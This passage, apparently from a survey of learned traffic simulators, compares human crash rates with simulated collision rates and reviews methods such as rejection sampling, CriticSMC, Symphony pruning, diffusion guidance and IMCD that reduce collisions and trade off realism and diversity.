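*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) divides police-reported crashes in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin areas from 2021 to 2024 by the miles people drove there. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) calls this the most recent analysis of its kind. Human drivers had 4.06 crash involvements per million miles, including 1.49 in crashes with injuries. A crash between two cars counts as two involvements, whoever caused it. The figures exclude freeways.

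Police records miss many crashes. The robotaxi operator Waymo cites a federal estimate that drivers do not report 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. To correct for the missing 32%, Waymo divides the police count by 0.68 in its human benchmark for injury crashes. It does not correct its benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments for underreporting. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) built benchmarks of this kind from state mileage and police data, matched to the vehicle types, roads and places of Waymo's service. Teoh and colleagues left the human figures uncorrected and instead removed from the robotaxi data any incident that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police.

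Cruise, a former robotaxi company, estimated a much higher crash rate of one crash per 15,414 miles, using data on human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports this figure and criticises several assumptions that make ride-hail driving look more dangerous than it is.

| Source | What counts | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
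| Teoh and colleagues | Any police-reported crash | 4.06 |
| Teoh and colleagues | Police-reported crash with injury | 1.49 |
| Waymo | Crash with injury, corrected for under-reporting | 3.91 |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.68 |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.23 |
| Cruise's estimate | Any crash by a ride-hail driver | 64.9 |
| Cruise's estimate | Impact at 5 mph or more | 11.8 |

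The two injury rates differ by a factor of 2.6, and under-reporting accounts for a factor of only 1.47. Location probably explains much of the rest, because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues' data cover the whole San Francisco urban area and give an injury rate of 1.27, compared with 7.25 in Waymo's data. A simulator of downtown San Francisco should therefore have more crashes than a simulator of its suburbs.

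The mix of crash types matters as well as the number of crashes, because a simulator could match the total and still be wrong if it produced only sideswipes. In Teoh and colleagues' human data, rear-end crashes make up 31% of involvements, angle crashes 29%, sideswipes 19% and single-vehicle crashes 13%.

### From miles to eight-second windows

Simulation studies usually report collisions per rollout, and a rollout on the Waymo data lasts eight seconds. If a driver has $\lambda$ crashes per mile and travels at $v$ miles per hour, the probability of a crash within $T$ seconds is approximately

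$$P \approx \lambda\,\frac{vT}{3600}.$$

At 30 mph, a car covers 0.067 miles in eight seconds, so the police-reported rate gives $4.06\times10^{-6}\times 0.067 = 2.7\times10^{-7}$, or one crash in 3.7 million eight-second windows. Applying the federal estimates of under-reporting to all the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted raises the rate to about 8.6 per million miles. The simulated rates in the table, 0.1% and 2.5%, span the usual range for learned simulators.

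| | Collisions per vehicle in 8 s at 30 mph | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|
| Human, police-reported | 0.000027% | 246,000 |
| Human, corrected for under-reporting | 0.000057% | 116,000 |
| Human ride-hail, Cruise's estimate | 0.00043% | 15,400 |
| Simulator at 0.1% | 0.1% | 67 |
| Simulator at 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.7 |

The lower simulated rate is about 3,700 times the police-reported human rate and 230 times the ride-hail estimate. Each car would crash about once every three miles at the higher simulated rate.

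The human and simulated collision rates do not use exactly the same units. The human rates are per vehicle, so they should be compared with a simulator's rate per agent. For a rate per scene, the comparison is a real scene with 50 cars, all moving at 30 mph, which would have a crash at most 0.0014% of the time. A simulated rate per time step makes the gap look smaller than it is. Parked cars also lower a simulator's average because they rarely cause collisions.

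The gap cannot be explained by simulators also counting contacts that nobody would report, such as two bumpers touching at walking pace. There would have to be thousands of these contacts for every police-reported crash. Scenes chosen for dense traffic have a higher real crash rate than average driving, but the rate is very unlikely to be a thousand times higher.

For ordinary scenes, then, the human collision rate is practically zero. In a test with 100,000 simulated vehicles, each driving for eight seconds, the expected number of police-reportable crashes is 0.03. Removing all collisions from such a test brings the collision rate closer to that of human drivers, as long as the other behaviour stays the same.

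### Real crashes and false ones in the logs

The Waymo dataset contains 570 hours of recordings. At an average of 30 mph, the recording cars would have covered 17,100 miles, a distance over which human drivers would be expected to have 0.07 police-reported crashes. Even if ten other cars were always in view and moving at the same speed, the expected number of crash involvements would be only about 0.8.

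So few miles are not enough to estimate how often people crash. If crashes occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of seeing none in $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda m = 3$. A record of 17,100 miles without a crash is therefore compatible with any rate up to 175 crashes per million miles, 43 times the police-reported rate. Estimating the rate to within about 10% requires about 100 crashes. At the police-reported rate, that would take 25 million miles, or 820,000 hours, of driving.

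The same recordings can show that a simulator collides far too often. They contain about 256,000 separate eight-second windows, and at a collision rate of 0.1%, the cars that made the recordings would alone have crashed in more than 250 of them.

In the Waymo logs, 0.56% of agents overlap another agent. This is about 20,000 times the human collision rate, so nearly all of these overlaps must be measurement errors. The recording software fits a rectangle to each vehicle from partial sensor data, and small errors can make the rectangles of nearby vehicles overlap. Suppose two parked cars are 0.4 m apart and the facing side of each rectangle has an error with a standard deviation of 0.15 m. The error in the gap then has a standard deviation of 0.21 m, and the rectangles overlap about 3% of the time. A simulator that takes vehicle sizes and starting positions from the log starts with the same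 overlaps.

Errors in position or in the map can also put a recorded car over the road edge. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed Waymo validation scenes by hand for *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* and found this in about 6% of them. In those scenes, a benchmark that rewards similarity to the recording can penalise a model for staying on the road.

Real minor contacts are hard to tell from these errors. According to Waymo, neither vehicle's velocity changed by as much as 1 mph in 41% of its robotaxis' reported crashes with other vehicles or objects. A tracker with errors of a few centimetres from one frame to the next would barely register such an impact. Developers can exclude agents that overlap at the start and report the log's infraction rate beside the simulator's, but they cannot recover a true crash rate from the agents' bounding boxes.

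### Which collisions count when traffic is replayed

A test with replayed traffic has to separate the planner's errors from the false collisions that replay causes. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) did this in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by counting only collisions with a vehicle in front of the planner's car, which excludes collisions where a replayed car hits it from behind.

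The DriveIRL planner generates 50 to 150 possible paths and uses a neural network trained on human driving to choose among them. It was tested on ten-second scenes from Las Vegas.

| Driver | Front collisions per scene |
|---|---|
| Recorded human | 0.0% |
| DriveIRL with a safety filter | 0.1% |
| DriveIRL without the filter | 0.3% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.5% |
| Constant speed along the lane | 16.1% |

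The test had 3,000 scenes, so a collision rate of 0.1% means about three collisions. The human driver had none, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.1%, so the test cannot reliably distinguish the human from the filtered planner. It does clearly distinguish the human from driving at constant speed.

Counting only front collisions can also miss crashes that the planner causes, such as when it changes lanes into a small gap and is hit from behind. This mattered little for Phan-Minh and colleagues, who had removed scenes with lane changes. Conversely, if the planner has driven further than the human did, a replayed car may merge into the space the planner now occupies, and the rule may count this as a front collision even though the planner did not cause it.

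The same question about blame arises with crash records. Each rear-end crash between two human drivers has one striking and one struck vehicle, so the two rates are equal, at 0.43 per million miles in Teoh and colleagues' data. Driverless Waymo cars struck another car from behind 0.04 times per million miles and were struck 0.26 times. Jang compared these roles across operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio of striking to being struck was about 0.12 for driverless cars and 1.0 for humans. This ratio measures how well a car avoids hitting others only if its own driving does not affect how often others hit it. A car that brakes abruptly gets hit more often, which lowers its ratio without making it safer.

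If a simulator counts only front collisions, its collision rate should therefore be compared with the rate at which human drivers strike other vehicles, not with the total of 4.06. Replay cannot show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time, because the log contains only that driver's response to what happened.

### Matching a simulator to crash records

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, tried to give a learned simulator the right number of crashes. They trained their system, NeuralNDE, on vehicle paths recorded at a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It has three main parts:

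1. A neural network predicts how each vehicle will move, given the recent movements of all vehicles. During training, a second network tries to distinguish simulated from recorded driving, which pushes the first towards realistic behaviour.
2. A conflict critic checks whether the predicted movements would lead to a collision. It lets some of these collisions happen and rejects the rest.
3. A safety mapping network replaces each rejected movement with a similar one that avoids the collision.

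If the network alone produces collisions at a rate $c$ and every correction works, a critic that accepts a share $a$ of those collisions gives a final rate of $ac$. To bring a simulator from 0.1% per window down to the police-reported human rate, the critic would have to accept one collision in 3,700. The correction step keeps the rest of the scene, so a long simulation can continue after a prevented crash, whereas a filter would discard the whole rollout.

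Yan and colleagues report that NeuralNDE matched real data on crash rate, type and severity, and on near misses, speeds, distances between vehicles and yielding. Matching the crash rate is weak evidence of realism, because the acceptance share can be set to produce it. The other comparisons are more informative, to the extent that the system was not tuned on them. The remaining crashes began as errors of a neural network, so their causes could be unrealistic even if their frequency is right. The method also needs reliable local crash records, because a rate from one area may be far off in another, as San Francisco's figures show.

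### How drivers avoid collisions

People have few collisions partly because they respond to emergencies, and a realistic simulator should reproduce those responses, including the ones that fail. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) models this behaviour with psychological mechanisms instead of a network trained on recordings. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to lead to preferred and unsurprising observations. A driver's preferences include keeping up speed, staying in the lane and not colliding.

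The model repeats the following steps:

1. **Perception.** The driver estimates another car's distance and speed from its apparent size and how fast that size grows. A car of width $w$ at distance $d$, approaching at relative speed $u$, appears to grow at a rate of about $wu/d^2$. The driver cannot detect growth below a threshold, so at twice the distance, the relative speed must be four times as high before the driver notices.
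2. **Prediction.** The driver imagines many possible paths for the other car and gives more weight to those that follow traffic rules. Once the other driver breaks a rule, the model relaxes this assumption.
3. **Accumulation of surprise.** The worse the current plan looks, the faster evidence against it builds up. The driver makes a new plan only when the total reaches a threshold.
4. **Planning.** The driver considers a limited number of plans for braking, steering and accelerating, and picks the best. Moving the foot between pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

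In one simulation, the driver is following another car at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds behind, when the car in front brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three situations. For a braking car ahead, they compared 896 simulations with published results on response times and braking strength. For an oncoming car that drifts into the driver's lane, they used data from a driving simulator experiment in Leeds, with 21 or 22 human responses to each of three angles of approach. They adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit these two situations, then tested the model without further changes on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path at an intersection. The human data for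 the third situation came from 52 people in a driving simulator in Canada.

When the car ahead braked, the model responded later if the gap was longer and braked harder if the situation was more urgent, as people do. It mostly braked at low speeds and mostly swerved at high speeds, often while braking. Schumann and colleagues found no human data detailed enough to test whether people do the same.

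The oncoming-car scenario shows most clearly why a human-like driver model must sometimes crash. Most people steered around the car when it crossed the lane steeply or only partly entered it. At the intermediate angle, the car headed straight for them, and most collided with it. The model collided in 82.3% of runs at this angle, and in 51.6% when it could consider ten times as many plans.

At the intersection, the model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human drivers'. Like them, it avoided most collisions when the turning car started from a stop and often collided when that car never slowed down. About 10% of people in the second case crashed without visibly reacting, possibly because they were distracted. The model does not represent distraction.

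Removing parts of the model showed which ones produced the human-like failures. Without the accumulation of surprise, the simulated driver responded much too fast. It avoided every collision with the car that never slowed down, but it usually crashed when the oncoming car only partly entered the lane, a situation in which most people avoided a crash. It crashed mostly because it braked to a stop and could no longer steer aside. Without uncertainty about the other car's path, the simulated driver avoided every collision at the intersection and with the oncoming car, so it was safer than people in these two situations but less like them. Swerving early works when the other car keeps coming, but may cause a crash if that car returns to its lane.

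The model's response times still varied less than people's, and it steered at least half a second later than they did when the oncoming car only partly entered the lane. The other car followed a fixed path in all three situations, so the results do not show how two drivers would respond to each other.

Learning such responses from ordinary recordings is difficult because emergencies are rare. If a driver spends two seconds in 100 hours braking hard to avoid a crash, those seconds make up 1/180,000 of the training data. A network can have an excellent average score and still handle them badly. Schumann and colleagues tested ADAPT, a neural network trained on driving data, in the situation with the oncoming car, and it did not match human behaviour well. They suggest that its training goal was too simple and its data contained too few critical situations. The test covered only one network in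 one situation, so it does not show that learned models must fail.

Recordings of vehicle positions also don't show what the driver saw or expected. A late response may come from distraction, from a closing speed too small to notice, or from trust that the other driver will yield, and all three can produce the same path. In an experiment, researchers can control these causes and put many people in the same emergency, which they cannot do with recordings of normal traffic. But people in a driving simulator know they cannot be hurt, and may respond differently on a real road.

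## Experiments that filter or steer samples away from collisions

Human drivers almost never collide within a few seconds. If simulated drivers collide too often, a developer can keep the learned model and change only how the simulator samples from it, either by discarding rollouts that collide or by steering each rollout so that fewer do. Several groups have measured how much these methods reduce accuracy and variety.

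### Trying again after a collision

Rejection sampling draws a rollout from the prior model and draws again if the rollout contains a collision. With unlimited attempts, this is equivalent to the exact filtering described earlier. Lioutas and colleagues allowed at most five attempts when they applied the method to ITRA at four sites from the INTERACTION dataset. ITRA received one second of history and drove one car for the next three seconds, while the simulator replayed all other vehicles from the log. The researchers drew six rollouts for each test case.

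Rejection sampling removed 30% of the collisions at a merging section in Germany and 63% to 77% at the other three sites. The minimum ADE over six samples changed by −2.3% to +1.6%, so the filter had almost no effect on accuracy.

At the merge, where ITRA collided at a rate of 2.5%, 70% of the collisions remained. If every attempt carried that same risk, five collisions in a row would happen about once in 100 million cases, so the remaining collisions must be concentrated in a few situations where almost every attempt fails. Repeated failures would be common if each new attempt redid only the latest action and not the whole rollout, because the car may already be too close to stop.

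Allowing rejection sampling more attempts does not necessarily help. Lioutas and colleagues also built a toy task in which a moving point must pass through a gate in a wall while other points chase it. The prior model, a random walk towards the goal, failed in 84% of runs, and rejection sampling with up to 1,000 attempts still failed in 78%.

### CriticSMC: scoring actions before simulating them

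CriticSMC, the main method that Lioutas and colleagues tested, uses the critic described earlier to deal with situations like these. SMC stands for sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that simulate several copies of a scene in parallel and repeatedly replace poor copies with duplicates of better ones. Each copy is called a particle. In the driving tests, CriticSMC repeated these steps ten times per simulated second:

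1. It starts from five particles, each with its own weight.
2. For each particle, ITRA proposes 128 candidate actions, which gives 640 in total. This is cheap because the network has to process the image of the scene only once per particle.
3. The critic scores every candidate from the last two images and the proposed action. The simulator does not run at this stage.
4. The algorithm draws five of the 640 candidates at random, favouring those with high scores. A particle with many good candidates may supply several of the five, and another may supply none.
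5. The simulator carries out these five actions and checks for collisions. The algorithm then sets new weights, which penalise actual collisions and cancel the preference that the critic introduced in step 4.

For example, suppose the critic rates one action twice as highly as another, and neither leads to a collision. The first action is twice as likely to be kept in step 4 but receives half the weight in step 5, so on average the two count equally. However, with only five particles, some distortion from the critic remains.

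The critic's score $Q$ estimates the logarithm of the chance of avoiding infractions from now on, if ITRA keeps driving:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r_t+\log \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\text{prior}}\big[e^{Q(s_{t+1},a')}\big].$$

Here $r_t$ is a fixed negative penalty if the step has an infraction and 0 otherwise. The expectation averages over the actions ITRA might choose next, so the score reflects how the simulated driver will probably behave.

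| Site | Sampling method | Collision rate | minADE₆ (m) | MFD (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, Germany | ITRA alone | 2.52% | 0.302 | 2.20 |
| | Rejection, five attempts | 1.76% | 0.307 | 2.36 |
| | CriticSMC | 1.03% | 0.345 | 2.20 |
| Intersection, US | ITRA alone | 0.874% | 0.397 | 3.14 |
| | Rejection, five attempts | 0.218% | 0.391 | 3.21 |
| | CriticSMC | 0.085% | 0.448 | 2.87 |
| Roundabout, US | ITRA alone | 0.583% | 0.408 | 3.10 |
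| | Rejection, five attempts | 0.133% | 0.405 | 3.02 |
| | CriticSMC | 0.066% | 0.444 | 2.97 |
| Roundabout, Germany | ITRA alone | 0.583% | 0.439 | 3.55 |
| | Rejection, five attempts | 0.216% | 0.429 | 3.50 |
| | CriticSMC | 0.083% | 0.445 | 3.42 |

CriticSMC removed between 59% and 90% of the collisions, and at every site it removed more than rejection sampling did. The minimum ADE rose by 1% at the German roundabout and by 9% to 14% at the other sites. MFD fell by 8% at the American intersection and by at most 4% elsewhere.

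The conditioning identity helps to show whether the missing collisions explain the higher error. If the collision rate of 0.874% counts colliding rollouts, about 5% of sets of six rollouts contain a collision. Exact filtering could then raise the error at the American intersection by the observed 5 cm only if the clean sets had an error about 1 m larger than the colliding sets they replaced. That is implausible when the average error is 0.40 m. The American roundabout gives a similar figure. Rejection sampling also removed three quarters of the collisions at the intersection while slightly lowering the error. Most of the rise there probably comes from CriticSMC's approximations, such as the small number of particles, and could shrink with more computation. At the two German sites, a difference of 0.2 to 0.3 m would account for the rise, so filtering itself may be the cause.

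An older particle method, which simulates each action before scoring it, removed only 13% of the collisions at the merge and raised the minimum ADE by 59%. Results on the toy task suggest that a large number of candidates helps when a critic chooses among them. With five particles, CriticSMC's failure rate fell from 37% of runs with one candidate action per particle to 3% with 1,024. The same increase lowered the failure rate of ordinary SMC, which has no critic, only from 49% to 42%.

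### How the choice of critic affects realism

CriticSMC can also run with a single particle. The critic then picks one of 128 candidate actions, the simulator carries it out, and the algorithm cannot undo the choice. In this mode, collisions fell by 45% to 69%, and the minimum ADE rose by 2% to 21%. Lioutas and colleagues used this mode at the merge to compare two definitions of the critic.

The soft critic is the one described above. The hard critic replaces the average over next actions with the maximum, which amounts to assuming that the driver always makes the best possible move. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 5, and after a certain action only one in a hundred next moves avoids it. The hard critic scores the action as 0, or perfectly safe. The soft critic scores it as $\log(0.01+0.99\,e^{-5})\approx-4.1$, close to the full penalty, because ITRA will probably not sample the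 safe move.

| At the merge, one particle | Collision rate | minADE₆ (m) | MFD (m) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITRA alone | 2.52% | 0.302 | 2.20 | 16.4 |
| Soft critic | 1.38% | 0.367 | 2.20 | 15.9 |
| Hard critic | 1.91% | 1.039 | 0.94 | 15.0 |

The hard critic did worse than the soft critic on every metric. It more than tripled ITRA's displacement error and removed over half of the diversity, yet prevented fewer collisions. Lioutas and colleagues attribute the high error to risk-averse driving, which fits the reduced progress. Based on its definition alone, the hard critic would be more likely to underestimate risk, so errors in the learned scores may have contributed.

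They also trained a driver from scratch with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method. It collided between 1.5 and 11 times as often as ITRA, its minimum ADE was 4 to 10 times as high, and its MFD was exactly zero. SAC had no model of human driving to start from, so its failure shows how useful such a model is but provides little evidence about reinforcement learning that starts with one.

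These tests involved one simulated car among replayed ones, so some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable, and the critic learned from driving among vehicles that never yield. The rollouts also lasted only three seconds, and a collision-free rollout may still end with the car heading straight for another vehicle. Longer simulations with many simulated agents would require much more filtering.

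### Pruning simulations that look unrealistic

A sampler can also discard simulations that look unrealistic for any reason, not only because of collisions. *Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this at Waymo with a discriminator, a network trained to tell simulated driving from recorded driving. Symphony runs 16 simulations of a scene in parallel. Every two seconds, it ranks them by the discriminator's scores, deletes the worse half and duplicates the rest. The pruned simulations are also used to train the driving model, so Symphony changes its prior model.

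Each simulation lasted ten seconds. In the main experiment, the model drove two cars in each scene, and the simulator replayed the others. The collision rate below is the share of scenes recorded by Waymo's own vehicles in which at least one of the two cars collided. Imitation here means training the network to predict the recorded action.

| | Collisions | ADE (m) | Best of 16, whole scene (m) | Route mismatch (×10⁻³) |
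|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 0.99% | | | |
| Imitation | 16.65% | 5.80 | 2.16 | 2.82 |
| Imitation and pruning | 1.84% | 4.83 | 2.07 | 5.28 |
| Imitation and route goals | 17.25% | 5.18 | 2.01 | 1.38 |
| Imitation, pruning and route goals | 1.80% | 4.30 | 1.96 | 1.24 |

Pruning removed almost nine tenths of the collisions and lowered both displacement errors. Only the measure in the last column got worse. For this measure, Igl and colleagues recorded how sharply the chosen branch curves wherever a lane branches. They then compared the distributions of these curvatures in simulation and in the logs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence that is zero when two distributions agree. Pruning nearly doubled this divergence because the simulated cars turned right too rarely. The best-of-16 error did not reveal the problem, since one right turn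 among 16 samples is enough to match a driver who turned right.

Repeated pruning can magnify a small preference. Suppose 30% of simulations contain a right turn, and each of these is 10% less likely than the others to survive a round of pruning. After five rounds, only 20% of the simulations contain a right turn. A filter that removed only collisions would keep most of the simulations, but Symphony deletes half of them every round, however good they are, so the share with right turns can fall even if no right turn ends in a collision.

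To fix this, Symphony chooses a route for each simulated car before the simulation starts. A separate network learns from the logs how often drivers take each route, and all 16 simulations share the route it draws. Pruning can then remove poorly driven right turns but can't change how often cars set out to turn right. On Waymo's own data, this brought the mismatch below that of plain imitation. On the public Waymo dataset, it lowered the mismatch from 5.84 to 2.82. That is still above plain imitation's 1.32, though the 2.82 has a standard error of 1.13.

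Adding route goals to pruning increased collisions in harder tests. When Igl and colleagues doubled the length of the simulation to 20 seconds, collisions occurred in 6.1% of scenes with pruning alone and 7.8% with pruning and goals. With eight simulated cars instead of two, the figures were 4.2% and 5.2%. Perhaps a car with a fixed route has fewer ways out of a conflict.

Symphony's lower displacement errors also warrant some caution because, as Igl and colleagues acknowledge, pruning can pass information about the recorded future to the simulation. The discriminator's scores depend on the replayed cars, whose movements reveal something about what really happened next.

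### Steering diffusion models with a cost

Many newer simulators use diffusion models. Such a model starts from random numbers and turns them into a plausible sequence of driving actions in a series of denoising steps, each of which removes some of the randomness. A developer can intervene at every step, a technique called guidance. If the network proposes an average $\mu_k$ for step $k$, guidance shifts it to

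$$\tilde\mu_k=\mu_k+\lambda\,\sigma_k\nabla J,$$

where $J$ is a score for the desired behaviour, $\nabla J$ is the direction in which that score rises fastest, $\sigma_k$ is the noise level, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The network's weights stay the same.

Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, let users write the score as a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. The score measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or breaks the rule. For "always keep more than 2 m away", a trajectory whose closest approach is 1.4 m scores −0.6. For rules about collisions, their system denoises the trajectories of all cars together, so that each can make room for the others. It also limits the size of each shift, because enforcing a rule strongly can make the driving unrealistic. Zhong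 and colleagues describe this conflict as inherent in many rules. For example, a car told to drive far above the speed limit cannot also drive like most people on a city street.

*Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a collision term that rewarded distance between nearby vehicles. The model simulated 32 agents for eight seconds in each of 500 scenes, chosen from the Waymo dataset for their interactions, and replanned once a second. The collision term cut the collision rate from 2.47% to 1.11% and raised mean ADE from 1.01 m to 1.11 m. The off-road rate fell from 1.21% to 1.15%, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

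Mean ADE may have risen because the guided cars kept larger gaps than people do, as one would expect from a closeness penalty, or because the rollouts varied more. Huang and colleagues found that using more denoising steps without guidance raised mean ADE but lowered minimum ADE, a sign of more varied and still plausible driving. They reported only the mean for the guided model, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Guidance also increased the time for one round of planning from 1.5 to 6.3 seconds with the full number of denoising steps.

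They also tested a term that pulls selected cars towards chosen end points. When those cars followed their individually most likely paths, 5.6% of agents collided and 6.2% left the road, because each path was predicted without accounting for the other cars' choices. When the same paths served only as goals for guidance, the rates were 2.2% and 1.3%, about the same as for the unguided model, so the diffusion model could evidently fit the goals into a consistent scene.

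*RiskFlow* used one steering term to keep cars on the road and a separate one to make them approach each other, which produces dangerous test scenes. With five steered cars per scene, the road term alone cut off-road driving from 4.25% to 2.01% for a diffusion model and from 2.03% to 0.89% for a faster one-step generator. ADE fell by about 2% in both cases. Almost no recorded driver leaves the road, so a road term, unlike a collision term, can help without changing how drivers share space.

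The dangerous-approach term was supposed to cause collisions, but adding it alone lowered the share of scenes with a collision from 48% to 33% for the diffusion model and from 49% to 45% for the one-step generator. Developers therefore need to measure what a guidance term does rather than assume it works as intended.

Driving became less realistic as more cars were steered this way. *RiskFlow* measured realism with a score between 0 and 1 that combined off-road driving, displacement errors and unusual accelerations. Its own method's score fell from 0.92 with two steered cars to 0.58 with ten, and every competing method's score also fell.

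*VFSI* (2025) takes the same approach to safety, penalising vehicles that come within 2 m of each other and applying the strongest guidance early in denoising, when the overall shape of the trajectory emerges. If the 2 m is measured between the cars' outlines, the penalty also discourages ordinary passes in a narrow street, but if it is measured between their centres, the penalty does little more than detect contact when two cars are side by side.

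### Telling the model where to go

Conditioning gives the model extra information about what a driver intends, without penalising any outcome. Lioutas, Ścibior and colleagues (2025), in *Control-ITRA*, retrained ITRA so that it accepts an optional point to drive towards, an optional target speed, or both. They used more than 1,000 hours of drone recordings from 19 countries. In the main test, both conditions came from the end of the recorded drive, and the model drew six rollouts for each case. The results over eight seconds were:

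| Model and condition | Mean ADE (m) | minADE₆ (m) | MFD (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITRA, none | 3.21 | 1.44 | 20.3 | 4% |
| Control-ITRA, none | 3.46 | 1.58 | 21.0 | 4% |
| Control-ITRA, waypoint | 2.18 | 1.11 | 8.6 | 3% |
| Control-ITRA, waypoint and speed | 2.06 | 1.21 | 5.5 | 2% |
| Variant trained on end points only, waypoint | 7.45 | 6.86 | 5.5 | 29% |

The conditions gave the model part of the answer, so its lower errors do not show that it had become more realistic. The loss of diversity also has a harmless explanation, since a driver with a known destination has fewer plausible routes. Without conditions, the same model was as varied as ITRA. A developer who wants varied traffic can therefore supply varied destinations. Adding a target speed to the waypoint lowered the mean error but raised the minimum error, the same disagreement between the two measures as in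 the fork example.

The variant in the last row was trained on four-second examples in which the waypoint was always the car's final position, so it learned to arrive after exactly four seconds. When the waypoint came from eight seconds ahead, the simulated cars rushed towards it and reached it 96% of the time, but collided in 29% of cases. Control-ITRA avoids this by placing waypoints at random distances along the recorded path during training.

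A test on unfamiliar maps avoided the leaked information, because the test environment supplied the waypoints and the other cars reacted. In traffic, waypoints cut collisions from 21% to 11% and road departures from 11% to 2%, but on the same maps without other traffic they raised road departures from 8% to 20%. A target speed of 55 km/h raised the collision rate in traffic from 22% to 40%, on roads where the model rarely reached that speed.

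### Building constraints into diffusion models

Guidance can satisfy a constraint and still produce motion that no real object would make. *Integration Matters* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with ten balls bouncing in a closed box. An unguided diffusion model let balls overlap in 39.8% of cases. A guidance method called MPGD eliminated the overlaps, but the balls jittered. Their largest jump between two frames was almost three times as long as in the unguided model, and their energy, which should stay constant, varied about 70 times as much.

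In Liang and colleagues' explanation of the problem, weak guidance leaves some violations in place, while strong guidance pushes a half-finished trajectory into a region where the network has no training examples, so its next denoising step is unreliable. Using fewer steps makes this worse because each push has to be larger.

One alternative is to train the model with the constraint. *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (2026) did this for DJINN, a diffusion model that generates the trajectories of all vehicles in a scene together. The method, MBM++, fine-tunes the trained model with a built-in correction for collisions and road departures. But its training examples are recorded trajectories with added noise. Liang and colleagues point out that when the noise is low, these examples rarely break a constraint, so the network gets little training in correcting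 the violations that remain late in its own sampling.

Their method, IMCD, trains on that process directly:

1. It starts from random noise and runs all the denoising steps, just as in normal use.
2. It measures collisions and road departures in the finished trajectories.
3. It traces the violations back through all the steps and adjusts a small set of added weights. The original network stays fixed.
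4. It also keeps the original training objective on recorded driving, to stop the model from drifting away from human behaviour.

A small network sets the correction strength for each situation, so nobody has to tune it by hand. Liang and colleagues tested the method at the same German merge where CriticSMC had performed worst, again with one second of history, three seconds of prediction and six samples.

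| Method | Off-road | Collisions | minADE₆ (m) | MFD₆ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJINN, unconstrained | 9.03% | 0.42% | 0.20 | 2.75 |
| MPGD, guidance only | 3.78% | 0.29% | 0.19 | 1.92 |
| MBM++ | 3.73% | 0.29% | 0.17 | 1.88 |
| DPOK, reward-based training | 5.45% | 0.03% | 3.45 | 1.90 |
| IMCD | 0.30% | 0.00% | 0.18 | 1.91 |

IMCD removed nearly all infractions and slightly lowered the minimum error, but MFD fell by 31%. Part of that loss may be harmless. If each rollout had an independent 9% chance of leaving the road, 43% of sets of six would contain at least one departure. Removing those sets would lower the average MFD from 2.75 to 1.91 m if their MFD was 3.85 m, twice that of the clean sets. This is conceivable, since one car leaving the road can determine the maximum distance. However, MFD fell just as much with MPGD and MBM++, which left about 40% of the departures in place, so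 some of the lost diversity was probably legitimate driving.

DPOK, which trains a diffusion model using a reward, produced samples as spread out as IMCD's, but even its best samples were 3.45 m from the logged trajectory on average.

CriticSMC's collision rate of 1.03% at this site is not directly comparable with these figures, because CriticSMC started from ITRA, whose collision rate was six times that of unconstrained DJINN. IMCD's advantage over DJINN is clearer, although DJINN's collision rate was already too low to fall much.

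The constrained model's cars still did not move quite like real ones. Liang and colleagues measured the highest sideways speed of any vehicle in a scene, which should be close to zero because cars do not slide sideways in normal driving. It was 0.02 in the recordings, 0.41 for unconstrained DJINN and 0.43 for the constrained model, IMCD. Removing the infractions did not fix this fault, which would not have shown up in any of the collision, displacement or diversity figures.

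## Experiments that penalise collisions during training

A filter or guidance term has to run in every simulation, because the underlying model keeps making the same mistakes. A developer can instead change the model's weights, either by adding a penalty for infractions to the training objective or by retraining on rollouts without infractions. The main experiments of this kind date from 2021 to 2023. Newer designs have replaced the simulators they used, but the experiments still give some of the clearest evidence on what a penalty makes worse.

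### The trade-off curve

When the penalty's weight is zero, the model imitates recorded drivers as well as it can, regardless of how often it collides. As the weight rises, collisions fall, and at some point the driving becomes less human-like. Plotting the infraction rate against displacement error for each weight gives a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, made up of the models that no other model beats on both measures.

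Suppose a simulator has a collision rate of 2% and a displacement error of 1.0 m. If a collision penalty changes these to 1% and 1.2 m, the model may have moved along the same trade-off curve, and a smaller penalty weight would move it back. If the penalty gives 1% and 1.0 m, the curve itself has improved. A single comparison can therefore show that the curve has improved only when neither measure gets worse. Otherwise, researchers have to try several weights.

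The plot also shows only collisions and mean error, and a model that stops turning right at the fork can improve on both despite its loss of diversity.

### TrafficSim: a penalty for overlapping

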